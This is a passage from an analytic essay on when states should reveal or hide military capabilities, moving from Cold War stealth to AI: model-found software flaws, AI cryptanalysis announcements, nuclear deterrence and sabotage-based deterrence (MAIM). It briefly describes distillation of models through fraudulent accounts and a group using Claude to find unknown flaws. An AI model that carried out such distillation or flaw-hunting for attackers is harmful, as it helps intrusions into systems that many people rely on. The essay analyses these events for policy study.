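The same collection contains the opening of the 1988 memorandum on which Green and Long relied. In it, CIA analysts thought that Soviet intelligence had a good understanding of American stealth from stolen technology, its own research and the Western press. The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter* adds that, according to the memorandum, 40 per cent of the references to Western press reports in Soviet writing on stealth were to one journalist, Bill Sweetman.

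The analysts also thought that secrecy had limited how much militarily useful information reached the press. Most articles repeated well-known techniques, and reporters mixed facts with guesses, which kept false rumours alive. The Pentagon reportedly added false information too.

The 1988 analysts suspected that the Soviet Union might already have a prototype stealth aircraft. If it did, little came of it, since Russia did not receive its first production Su-57, its first operational stealth fighter, until 2020. The 1985 forecast was much more accurate. It may even have been too cautious, but we cannot know how fast the Soviet Union would have caught up if its economy had not collapsed.

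These estimates are a fairer test of Green and Long's theory than the submarine case, because analysts wrote them before the 1988 unveilings. The analysts expected the rival to need at least ten years to respond, and the government then revealed its aircraft, as the theory predicts when a rival is slow to respond. But no document here shows that officials revealed the aircraft for that reason, and the need to test the bombers and train crews on them would have made it hard to wait much longer anyway.

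### Making the rival pay

A state can also reveal a weapon to get its rival to spend money on a response. A countermeasure, normally a loss for the weapon's owner, can then be a gain if it costs the rival more than it costs the owner.

Mahnken suggests asking five questions before revealing a weapon: how much the rival thinks it matters, how his military bureaucracy will react, how quickly he can counter it, how much effort that will take, and how soon the owner can follow it with something new. The questions about speed, effort and follow-up largely overlap with responsiveness and uniqueness. The question about bureaucracy is more original, because its purpose is to identify a rival who will respond wastefully.

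The Soviet Union seemed to be such a rival. From 1945 to the early 1960s it spent more on air defence than on nuclear weapons. Even after long-range missiles made bombers less important, air defence took about 15 per cent of its military budget, roughly as much as the navy. American strategists hoped that new bombers would encourage this spending.

The SA-5 missile and the MiG-25 fighter, Lewis's example of a poor Soviet investment, were partly a response to the B-70 bomber. Mahnken adds that they were also a response to other fast, high-altitude American aircraft, most of which never entered service. President Kennedy reduced the B-70 to a few experimental aircraft in 1961. Six years later the Soviet Union was still speeding up deployment of the SA-5, with more than 40 sites identified. The United States caused this waste by accident, since it had meant to build the B-70 and spent a great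 deal on it before cutting the program back.

The B-1 was a more deliberate attempt. It was designed to fly very low, where radar has trouble distinguishing an aircraft from the ground beneath it, so the Soviet Union needed interceptors with radar that could detect aircraft flying below them. Reagan revived the programme in 1981, and the Air Force bought 100 of them.

Air & Space Forces Magazine explained in 1986 that stealth would force the Soviet Union to build new defences while keeping its existing ones for as long as the United States flew B-52s and B-1s. This might leave less money for its offensive missiles. Soviet officers evidently understood the idea, since their army newspaper accused Washington of using stealth for "economic attrition".

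Mahnken reports that after the F-117's deployment in 1983, the Soviet Union increased its air defence budget by 8 per cent a year. At that rate, spending doubles in nine years. If air defence still took 15 per cent of the military budget, the first year's increase came to about 1.2 per cent of that budget. The increase strained a weak economy but was much too small to have ruined it.

It is hard to show that stealth caused the increase. The F-117 was still secret in 1983, so its unveiling could not have been the reason. Soviet leaders may have been responding to Brown's announcement or to press reports, but they also faced the revived B-1 and new cruise missiles. If the CIA was right that a new system took about ten years to develop, work on most of the radars, missiles and interceptors that entered service in the mid-1980s must have begun before 1980. Stealth might have persuaded Moscow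 to buy more of them, but it did not prompt their design.

The Soviet Union had also been spending heavily on air defence long before stealth. The State Department's *Sino-Soviet Air Defense Capabilities Through Mid-1966* (1961), an intelligence estimate, describes a high-priority effort that was already installing missile sites on a large scale. In 1980 Brown estimated that the Soviet Union had probably spent more than $100 billion on air defence. Weinberger claimed in 1987 that American bombers had forced it to spend over $120 billion. The two men may have counted different things, but most of the money had clearly been spent before stealth could have had any effect.

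Better evidence would be a Soviet budget document that named stealth as the reason for a purchase, or large orders for equipment useful only against stealth. Without such evidence, the safest conclusion is that stealth made an existing investment less valuable. Weinberger hoped for this too, writing that stealth would make much of the Soviet network obsolete. That would have been a military advantage for the United States even if Moscow had spent no more money.

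The United States also spent heavily on research, secrecy and a fleet of bombers that it cut from 132 to 21 after the Cold War. Mahnken recognises that it could afford an expensive competition because its economy was much bigger than the Soviet Union's. He doubts that the same approach would work against China unless each response cost China far more than it cost the United States.

### Whether stealth deterred anyone

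Brown said in 1980 that the potential of stealth was already affecting the military balance. Soviet leaders took the technology seriously. The CIA judged in the 1980s that Soviet leaders expected new American weapons to make air defence increasingly difficult. But these records contain no sign that they gave up a plan or made a concession because of stealth.

Such evidence would be hard to find even if stealth did deter Soviet leaders. They already believed they could not win a nuclear war, so a bomber more likely to reach Moscow added little. Stealth might have mattered more in Central Europe, where the Soviet General Staff thought it could win a conventional war. The F-117 could have shaken that confidence by threatening bridges and headquarters behind the front. But the Pentagon refused to acknowledge the F-117 for the aircraft's first five years, so Soviet planners had to guess the force's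 size and performance and could not include it in their calculations.

Stealth could also have made a crisis more dangerous. At the 1980 news conference, a reporter asked whether an invisible bomber would be a first-strike weapon. Brown said no, because the Soviet Union would see it in time to retaliate, though not in time to shoot it down. But by 1986, Air & Space Forces Magazine was describing the B-2 as perhaps the best hope of finding and destroying mobile Soviet missiles. Those missiles were part of the Soviet second-strike force, so a Soviet planner who read both statements would probably have been less reassured by Brown's answer.

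Outside the Cold War, the clearest cases are failures. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in August 1990, nearly two years after the United States unveiled the F-117, and did not withdraw when it sent the aircraft to the region. Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president, had seen what the F-117 did to Iraq and still refused NATO's demands over Kosovo in 1999. Both may have doubted that the United States and its allies would accept a long war, and a stealth aircraft would have done little to convince them otherwise.

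## What an AI capability gives away when it is shown

American analysts expected the Soviet Union to need at least ten years to counter stealth, partly because doing so required new hardware. An AI capability is mostly software, so a rival may be able to counter it in months. But its owner may also be able to replace it in months, so Green and Long's two tests can conflict, with the rival's responsiveness favoring concealment and the capability's lack of uniqueness favoring disclosure.

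What a demonstration gives away also depends on the kind of AI. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Lonergan (2025) argues that AI is more like electricity than a nuclear weapon, because it improves other equipment and activities. A flaw in a web browser, a drone that steers itself and a general-purpose model can all be "AI capabilities", but showing them gives away very different things.

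### Software flaws found by AI

A software flaw is close to a purely clandestine capability. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-110HTZ5M · jsrsasign* describes a flaw in a free code library that other programs use to make digital signatures. In one common setting, the library made its secret keys from predictable numbers. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had a security firm tell the library's maintainer. To fix the flaw, the library only has to take its numbers from a secure source, and the flaw is then useless against anyone who installs the new version.

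Attackers can lose the use of a flaw before they exploit it. In May 2026 Google reported attack code for a previously unknown flaw, the first such code it believed someone had developed with AI. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) explains that the code would have bypassed two-factor authentication, a second identity check, on a popular open-source system. The attackers planned to use it widely, but Google found it and told the vendor. Google attributed the code to AI partly because its comments explained too much and it included an invented severity rating.

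A government could hardly deter anyone with a secret flaw in a rival's software, because it would have to explain the flaw or use it in an attack, and the rival could then fix it. It might do better to show that it has a good way of finding flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic said that a model called Claude Mythos Preview had found "thousands" of major flaws in operating systems, browsers and other software, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The owner of such a model can disclose some flaws as proof while keeping the others and the model itself, which is harder to replace than any one flaw.

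Another difference from the Cold War is that rival countries now run much of the same software, whereas Soviet radar protected only the Soviet Union. In October 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged users to repair flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers everywhere. A government that hides such a flaw so it can attack a rival also leaves its own banks and hospitals exposed. Telling the software's maker therefore helps protect the government's own country, a benefit that telling Moscow about underwater microphones never had.

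AI also makes a flaw less likely to stay hidden. Axelrod and Iliev reported a low rediscovery rate for browser flaws, but the people searching for those flaws did not have today's models. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to find several unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates in Hunan. If many groups search the same code with similar models, they will presumably find more of the same flaws.

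Under Axelrod's rule, the owner of a secret flaw has less reason to wait when the flaw is less likely to survive unused. Suppose that in the earlier die example, the flaw has only a 30 per cent chance of surviving another year unused. The threshold for using it is then 0.9 × 3.5 × 0.3, or about 0.95, which is lower than any roll of the die, so the owner should use the flaw at the first opportunity, or report it and benefit from the repair. This is worrying in a crisis between two states with large collections of flaws, because both have a reason to attack before the collections lose their value.

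### AI in weapons and military planning

An AI-directed weapon usually keeps working after the enemy learns about it. Lonergan notes that AI already lets drones evade countermeasures and close in on their targets. An enemy can defeat an ordinary drone by jamming its radio link to the pilot, but jamming won't stop a drone that doesn't need the link, even if the enemy knows that in advance.

The enemy could still try to fool the drone, particularly if he knew what its software looked for. Edward Geist, whom Lonergan cites, thinks AI may help the hiding side more than the searching side. The details of the software are therefore worth protecting even when the weapon's existence is not. Green and Long quote Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, as saying in 2016 that his department would reveal some things for deterrence and conceal others for an advantage in war. Autonomous weapons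 suit this policy quite well, because a government can display the aircraft while keeping its code secret.

Displaying a drone proves little about its AI. Foreign radar can follow a missile test, but a film of a drone hitting a tank doesn't show whether software or a distant pilot was steering, or what would have happened if the tank's crew had tried to deceive the drone. Two drones that look identical in a parade may perform very differently, and their owner can replace the software the night before a war. Lonergan concludes that this opacity and the incentives for secrecy make AI capabilities especially hard to signal by revealing them.

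A planning system is even harder to show, because it produces advice. Foreign observers of an exercise might see a headquarters react unusually fast, but they couldn't tell how much the software had contributed. Hiding the system completely would also be a mistake. Green and Long report that one American war gamer described secret capabilities as "magic pixie dust", because players had to trust that they existed and would work. Officers who first use their planning software in a war may use it as badly as the French used the *mitrailleuse*.

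A state will therefore probably let many officers practise with its planning system, and its rivals will learn that the system exists. They may have access to a similar model, but they would still have to reorganise their headquarters around it, which could take much longer than obtaining the software.

Autonomy and speed can make a threat more believable, but Lonergan points out that they can also make it less useful. Following Schelling, she argues that deterrence needs reassurance as well as a threat, because the rival must believe he will escape punishment if he backs down. If an AI system may strike too quickly for anyone to stop it, or the rival doesn't know whether anyone can, he has less reason to back down. So the owner may need to show how people can halt the system as well as what it can do. American and Chinese officials have struggled even to agree on what human control of such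 weapons means.

### A general model ahead of its rivals

Letting people use a general model is the most convincing way to show it, and is also how its owner sells it. Every customer can then test the model, and so can a rival's engineers, who may learn to imitate it.

In "distillation", developers put a very large number of questions to a stronger model and train a weaker one on the answers, without needing to see the stronger model's internal workings. Lawfare reports that Anthropic blamed Chinese laboratories for 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling US models. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) traces the campaign back to 2024. According to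 CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

The agencies have an interest in attributing Chinese progress to theft, and Chinese engineers have clearly done a lot of original work. A copy may also be weaker than it looks. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a White House claim that distilled models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, but a model trained on another model's answers may do well on similar questions and badly on new ones. Its owner could then overestimate his own strength.

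Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do but gave access only to selected organisations. A Chinese commentator translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* described this as telling the world about the model's abilities while refusing to let it use them. Rivals cannot distil a model that they cannot query, so restricting access avoided some of the risk of revealing it. They can still try to steal the model, and they know from the announcement which company to target. Harold Brown avoided that risk by not naming the companies working on stealth.

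Theft would be worse than imitation because a thief with a copy of the model itself gets everything at once. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would most improve AI security. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems ranked first in importance. Such a strategy would reverse the usual Cold War problem, because the government would use other threats to protect the capability instead of using the capability to threaten.

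### Proving a result without giving away the method

Anyone with the right training can check the answer to a mathematical problem without seeing the machine that found it. This kind of proof was rarely available for Cold War weapons. In 2026 AI companies used it to show what their models could do in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who signed them.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced attacks on a fairly safe target, 1024-bit RSA, an old form of encryption that current standards have abandoned. According to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, DeepMind's AI agents made the best known attack on certain digital signatures 1,600 times more efficient, provided the attacker controls about half of the data being signed. They also reduced the average work needed to break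 each further key in a large batch by a factor of 30. The 2048-bit keys that banks and messaging services use were not at risk. Google therefore gave up little by announcing the attacks, but the attacks were only indirect evidence of what its agents could do to an enemy's current systems.

DeepMind worked with researchers at the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria. In September, researchers from the same two institutions had published an attack on a simple form of RSA. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that the attack reduced the work for a 1024-bit key from about 2⁸⁰ operations to 2⁶⁵, a factor of roughly 33,000, and that AI tools might help to speed it up further. DeepMind's agents probably started from this work, which a rival's agents can also read. If so, a published attack helped AI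 to produce a better one within about two months.

Hiding the method gives only partial protection, because a rival who knows that a problem has a solution will search harder. Google may have discovered this in March 2026. According to MindStudio's *Google's 2029 Quantum Deadline*, it published a "zero-knowledge proof" that quantum computers could break existing encryption more easily than people had thought. Such a proof convinces a checker that a claim is true without revealing why, but rivals still learn that a solution exists.

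But Coinlive later reported that two students with AI agents had recovered about 80 per cent of an undisclosed Google result, apparently the same one, in a weekend. The claim came from the founder of their company, who was launching a public contest on the problem, so it may be exaggerated. Even half that progress would suggest that a method does not stay secret for long once everyone knows it exists.

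AI models also seem to need to be told that a problem can be solved. In July Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* puts the cost at about $100,000 each and reports that the model halved HAWK's effective key strength in 60 hours. The researchers also published their prompts, which Willison (2026) quotes. In one, they complained that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". Anyone who has read about the result can now truthfully tell a model that such problems can be solved.

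Other countries learned from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, but they still needed expensive plants to make the material for one. Once an AI capability has been shown, searching for a way to reproduce it costs far less.

In December 2026 the American government tried to publish a warning while keeping the mechanism secret. The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that they did not identify which encryption. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat but expected such capabilities to spread, including to criminals and American adversaries. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been "briefed on something" and could not give all the details, according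 to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

The agencies had to speak publicly because they wanted Americans to upgrade their systems, but their advice may be a clue to the weakness. They urged everyone to move to newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which suggests that the weakness is in something older. A foreign intelligence service with good models now knows roughly where to look. It may not need to hurry, because an upgrade cannot protect messages it has already copied. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are storing encrypted data to read later.

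### Costly signals and accidental ones

All these results came with public evidence, but many AI announcements do not, and a company that wants customers has as much reason to boast as Khrushchev had. In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*, a study of how governments and companies can make their statements about AI believable. It describes four kinds of "costly signal", which differ in when the sender bears the burden.

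| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public promise | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building expensive test facilities |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, after the commitment | Continuing to account for the AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though it may recover some of the money | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

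These signals are mostly about intentions. A government that builds a test facility shows that it takes testing seriously, but not that its models are powerful. Spending on data centres comes closer to signalling strength, since a weak rival could not afford it, but even an enormous data centre may produce a disappointing model. CSET also argues that officials should decide whether, how and through which channel to reveal a capability, and that matching messages from government and industry are more credible.

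In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage points out that the information needed to prove that an AI project is harmless may also expose its owner's security or trade secrets. He suggests that neutral auditors could confirm some claims without passing on all the evidence.

Withholding a model is weak evidence that it is powerful. The company gives up sales, but a company with a poor model would give up fewer, so it could bluff at little cost. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, called the restrictions on Mythos "fear-based marketing" before limiting access to its own hacking model, according to eWeek's *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow*. The software flaws that Mythos found were better evidence, because the software's makers could check them.

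CSET also warned that some signals are unintentional and that companies may see the costs differently from governments. Events in November 2026 supported this warning. On Friday 27 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI laboratories would soon release a major theoretical result in code-breaking, and that it would not endanger systems in use. On Sunday, Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer, posted a link to a new group of cryptographers who advise on such discoveries. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that Weis then said his post was not an announcement.

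Hours after the post, an organiser of a cryptography workshop at MIT changed the title of a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion", which only added to the speculation, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, wrote that he had heard from a few people that someone had broken RSA-2048, which protects much of online banking. Germany's cybersecurity agency began to examine the claim, although no laboratory had said it had such a capability.

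One cryptographer who had seen the real paper, Nadim Kobeissi, tried to prove this without revealing its contents. He posted a "hash" of the title, a string of characters that anyone could compute from the title but nobody could turn back into it. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026) reports that less than an hour later someone posted a title with the same hash and thanked Google's Gemini model for its help. A hash hides a title only if people can't guess the title, and by then they had plenty of clues.

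On Monday evening Anthropic published papers reporting that unreleased Claude models had found a faster way for quantum computers to attack lattice-based encryption, a newer type designed to resist such attacks. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) explains that the attack would need a quantum computer with more parts than there are atoms in the observable universe. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Kobeissi later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". Anthropic had sensibly shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government, but each extra reader was a possible source of rumours.

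The scare lasted a weekend and did little obvious harm. It might have been more dangerous if the rumour had concerned military communications and the government investigating it had been in a crisis with the United States.

### Whether governments saw Mythos as a military signal

Military readers noticed Mythos quickly. Small Wars Journal (2026) acknowledged that the model was "not a purpose-built cyber weapon", but expected models like it to leave American forces working with networks they could not fully trust. On this view, the danger from Mythos is constant low-level trouble, rather than a single decisive blow that a government could threaten in order to deter a rival.

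The American government treated the next version as potentially useful to foreign militaries. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, cites a Reuters report that the commerce secretary's letter mentioned that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) adds that Anthropic shut off the models for everyone to ensure compliance. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards.

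Washington wanted to keep the models away from its rivals, but its order probably also advertised how capable the models were. Anyone could dismiss Anthropic's own warnings as salesmanship, whereas a government has much less reason to exaggerate when it is cutting off a leading American company's customers.

On 24 June Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, presented what he called "China's version of Mythos". He said that such a powerful weapon "cannot be held only by others", and warned of "one-way transparency" if Americans could search Chinese systems for flaws but China could not search American ones. Zhou belongs to China's top political advisory body, but he was also selling a product, which gave him a reason to exaggerate the threat.

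In August The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* relayed a Bloomberg report that Chinese officials thought models like Mythos could serve as offensive weapons and were preparing possible sanctions in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. In September Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Martin points out that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

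This is good evidence that the Chinese government saw a commercial product as a measure of American military strength. There is no sign that it took the product as a message from Washington or made any concessions as a result. Its response looks more like the American reaction to Sputnik, with alarm, a domestic equivalent and plans to retaliate. Chen also had an audience at home and may have wanted support for his ministry's work. He listed six risks from AI, beginning with threats to the Communist Party's political and ideological security.

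American officials sent their own signal with the December warning about encryption, perhaps unintentionally. The NSA published it with an opening line saying that the United States has "long led the world" in advanced technologies. A Chinese reader could take it as advice to American banks or as a boast about American code-breaking.

### How long a lead lasts

Most estimates of how far Chinese AI lags behind American AI come from people with something to gain. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic put Chinese model makers about 12 months behind the leading American ones and thought the Chinese companies could have tools as sophisticated as Mythos by 2027. Zhou conceded in June that Chinese models were still 20 to 30 per cent behind in "base capability". But he claimed to have matched Mythos by combining weaker models with human expertise, databases of known flaws and automated tools.

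His product appeared less than three months after Mythos Preview. It had reportedly found 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3 per cent. That is far from proof that it equals Mythos Preview. Still, a rival with a weaker general model can concentrate on one military task and catch up there first, so a particular advantage may not last as long as the gap between models suggests.

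CyberScoop reports that in June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) expected the hacking abilities of restricted American models to become broadly available within the year, despite the companies' efforts. They could then reach many countries and criminal groups, including some that Washington was not trying to deter. By September reports of software flaws had reached record levels, but attacks had not yet risen in proportion, according to Martin. Defenders may have been using much of the new ability.

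A lead of about a year is very short by Cold War standards. The US Navy kept much of its advantage over Soviet submarines for more than a decade after John Walker started selling its secrets. In Green and Long's terms, rivals are highly responsive to a leading AI model, but the model is not very unique if its owner can soon produce a better one. In the earlier worked example, that combination made revealing the weapon only just worthwhile.

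The companies' habits fit this result. Anthropic used unreleased models for its lattice research, so the models its rivals could buy were not its best. Each model on sale, like the nearly obsolete weapon Lewis suggested showing, leaves rivals wondering what has replaced it, as long as the company has a better one in reserve.

A government would find it harder to use such a lead to win a political concession. Negotiations between great powers often take more than a year, and a rival that expects to catch up by then has good reason to keep talking and concede nothing.

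## Hidden AI leads, nuclear deterrence and mutual observation

A lead of about a year may be too short to win a political concession, but it would be long enough to fight a nuclear war. If AI let one state destroy nearly all of a rival's second-strike force in a single attack, the rival would have no time to catch up. Nuclear deterrence depends on neither side being able to do this, so surprise would matter more here than in any other use of AI.

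### What a disarming strike requires

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists what an attacker would have to do to avoid nuclear retaliation. It must keep the rival from launching its missiles on warning, find and destroy its submarines and mobile launchers, hit every silo, and shoot down any surviving missiles. The attacker's leaders must also be willing to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks cost, not physics, has prevented such an attack so far, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut that cost tenfold by automating most of the engineering.

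The argument depends on how much each side must spend to offset the other's spending. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the advantage would shift to the defender.

But that example assumes a hundredfold reduction in cost. A tenfold reduction would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Pimpale also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend between about half and 70 per cent of their money on research and administration. If AI did all of that work for nothing, their total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require much cheaper manufacturing. Some manufacturing costs might fall that far, because the price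 of a component also includes engineering. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Even with such savings, a tenfold reduction looks like a high estimate.

An attacker also needs to be almost perfect. Suppose the rival has 1,000 warheads, the strike destroys 95 per cent of them and interceptors stop 90 per cent of the rest. Five warheads still arrive. James Fearon, the bargaining theorist, argues in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AI will not make such a strike reliable. Nobody can rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its computers from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons.

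### Finding the submarines

Pimpale suggests finding submarines with two kinds of satellite. One would use radar, which works at night and through cloud, to look for the faint wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. The other would use laser pulses, which can reach submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028.

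Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, is much more doubtful. Radar can sometimes detect a submarine's effects on the surface, but he found no evidence that it can reliably track one moving slowly at great depth. Any search of an ocean also involves deciding, thousands or millions of times an hour, whether a sensor has detected a submarine or only noise. Making the sensor more sensitive overwhelms its operators with false alarms, but making it less sensitive causes it to miss submarines.

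He works out how long a search might take. Suppose five Russian missile submarines patrol 3 million square kilometres, each in an area the Americans already know, and ten American attack submarines look for them. Each American submarine detects everything within 10 kilometres and travels at 10 kilometres an hour, so it searches 200 square kilometres an hour. If the Russian submarines stayed still, the Americans would find all five in 63 days. If they moved, the Americans would need about 180 days to have a 95 per cent chance of finding any given one. Their chance of having found all five would be about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent after 180.

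To get the 180-day result in one day, the attacker would need 180 times as many hunters, or 1,800 vehicles with sonar as good as an attack submarine's. The US Navy had 50 attack submarines in 2022. Cheap drones might make such numbers affordable, which is the kind of change Pimpale predicts. But a small drone cannot carry a long array of microphones, and it would have to operate in waters that Russia can fill with mines, sensors and decoys. The drones would also have to keep following every submarine they found until the attack.

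Stefanick thinks AI will help the side hiding submarines at least as much as the side searching for them. A defender can continuously record its home waters, train its software on the recordings, and generate false submarine noises. He expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years. His judgement of AI may be out of date, since he wrote before most of the recent progress. His argument from physics is stronger, because a quieter submarine produces less sound for any software to analyse.

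American submarines are the safest because they patrol an area about ten times as large as Russian or Chinese submarines do. So if AI does endanger submarines, it will probably threaten Russia's and China's long before those of the United States.

### Mobile missiles, warning systems and interceptors

The same radar satellites could look for missile launchers on land, which are easy to destroy once an attacker knows where they are, but decoys work on land too. Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, notes that both armies in Ukraine use decoys that imitate the appearance, radar echo and heat of real weapons. If a state deployed nine convincing decoys for every launcher, its enemy would have to destroy ten times as many targets. AI could also help the defender insert false images into the enemy's satellite feed.

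An attacker could try to disrupt the rival's warning and command systems instead. Pimpale doubts that anyone could take over a warning system outright, but thinks AI might find software flaws that an attacker could use to delay it or make its operators distrust it. The rival would have little time to recover, because a submarine-launched missile on a low path can travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

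A software attack is the easiest of these threats to keep secret, because it needs no factories or launch sites. But like CANOPY WING, the alleged American programme against Soviet military communications, it would rely on flaws that the rival might fix at any time. A government worried about losing its communications may also build a backup, as the Soviet Union did with Perimetr.

The attacker might put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit to stop the surviving missiles. The United States abandoned a similar plan, Brilliant Pebbles, because of its cost, but is pursuing space-based interceptors again as part of its Golden Dome programme.

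A government might conceal the AI that designed the satellites, but it could not hide a project of this size, because other countries would see the launches. Stefanick makes this point about satellites for tracking submarines, which rivals could prepare to jam or deceive well in advance. A complete surprise is therefore unlikely. A state could more plausibly hide how well its satellites worked, or a software attack that made its visible weapons much more dangerous.

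### Hiding the lead or revealing it

Green and Long's reasoning implies that a state able to disarm its rival should hide that capability. The capability would be hard to replace, and a rival that knew about it would do everything possible to counter it. But while it stayed hidden, it could be used only in an attack.

The lead might not last, either, because the rival could build more submarines, fix the flaw or develop similar AI. Under Axelrod's rule, a state whose secret is about to expire has a reason to use it soon. Most leaders would still be appalled by the idea of attacking, and unsure that it would work. The danger is greatest in a crisis, when leaders who already expect a war may believe they could win it this month but not next year.

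Pimpale expects the leading state to have enormous leverage, because it could credibly threaten to win almost any war. But to use that leverage, it would have to convince its rival that the threat was real. It might tell Moscow where all the Russian submarines were without explaining how it knew. Lewis imagined almost the same demonstration and feared it would provoke an immediate attack.

A rival that did not attack could build more missiles and disperse them. It could also prepare to launch on warning, or threaten the satellites, data centres and chip factories behind the American lead. No treaty would limit a Russian build-up, since New START, which capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026).

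Some of these responses are much safer than others. Sending more submarines to sea makes a disarming strike harder and gives leaders more time to think, while launching on warning leaves them only minutes. Automation could remove leaders from the decision. Rehman points out that North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Some American analysts want an AI version of the Dead Hand for the United States.

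A rival may do all this even if the AI threat is imaginary. Karl Mueller of RAND stresses in Kreps and colleagues' collection that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty is the main danger, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees because he thinks racing makes companies and governments careless about safety and security. Kreps's proposal depends on the race being open as well as fast, but competitors usually have good reasons to keep secrets.

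### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could deter each other from seeking dominance through AI. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They worried that a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, might be able to overpower all the others.

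Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival getting close to such a position threatens to sabotage the rival's project. It might begin by secretly interfering with model training, then move to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centre. The rival holds back because it expects its project to fail, which is deterrence by denial. Unlike mutual assured destruction, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of acting first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

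Their clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and might turn a small lead into an enormous one. They want governments to discuss such limits and agree on a ladder of responses.

A state planning sabotage cannot threaten to use a particular software flaw without giving its rival a chance to fix it. It can safely threaten a missile strike, because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily. But few governments would readily believe that another country was willing to bomb a nuclear power.

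Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because it would steer the state towards less alarming methods and make it spend money on protection. That may be true, but the threat would then only slow the project, not deter it.

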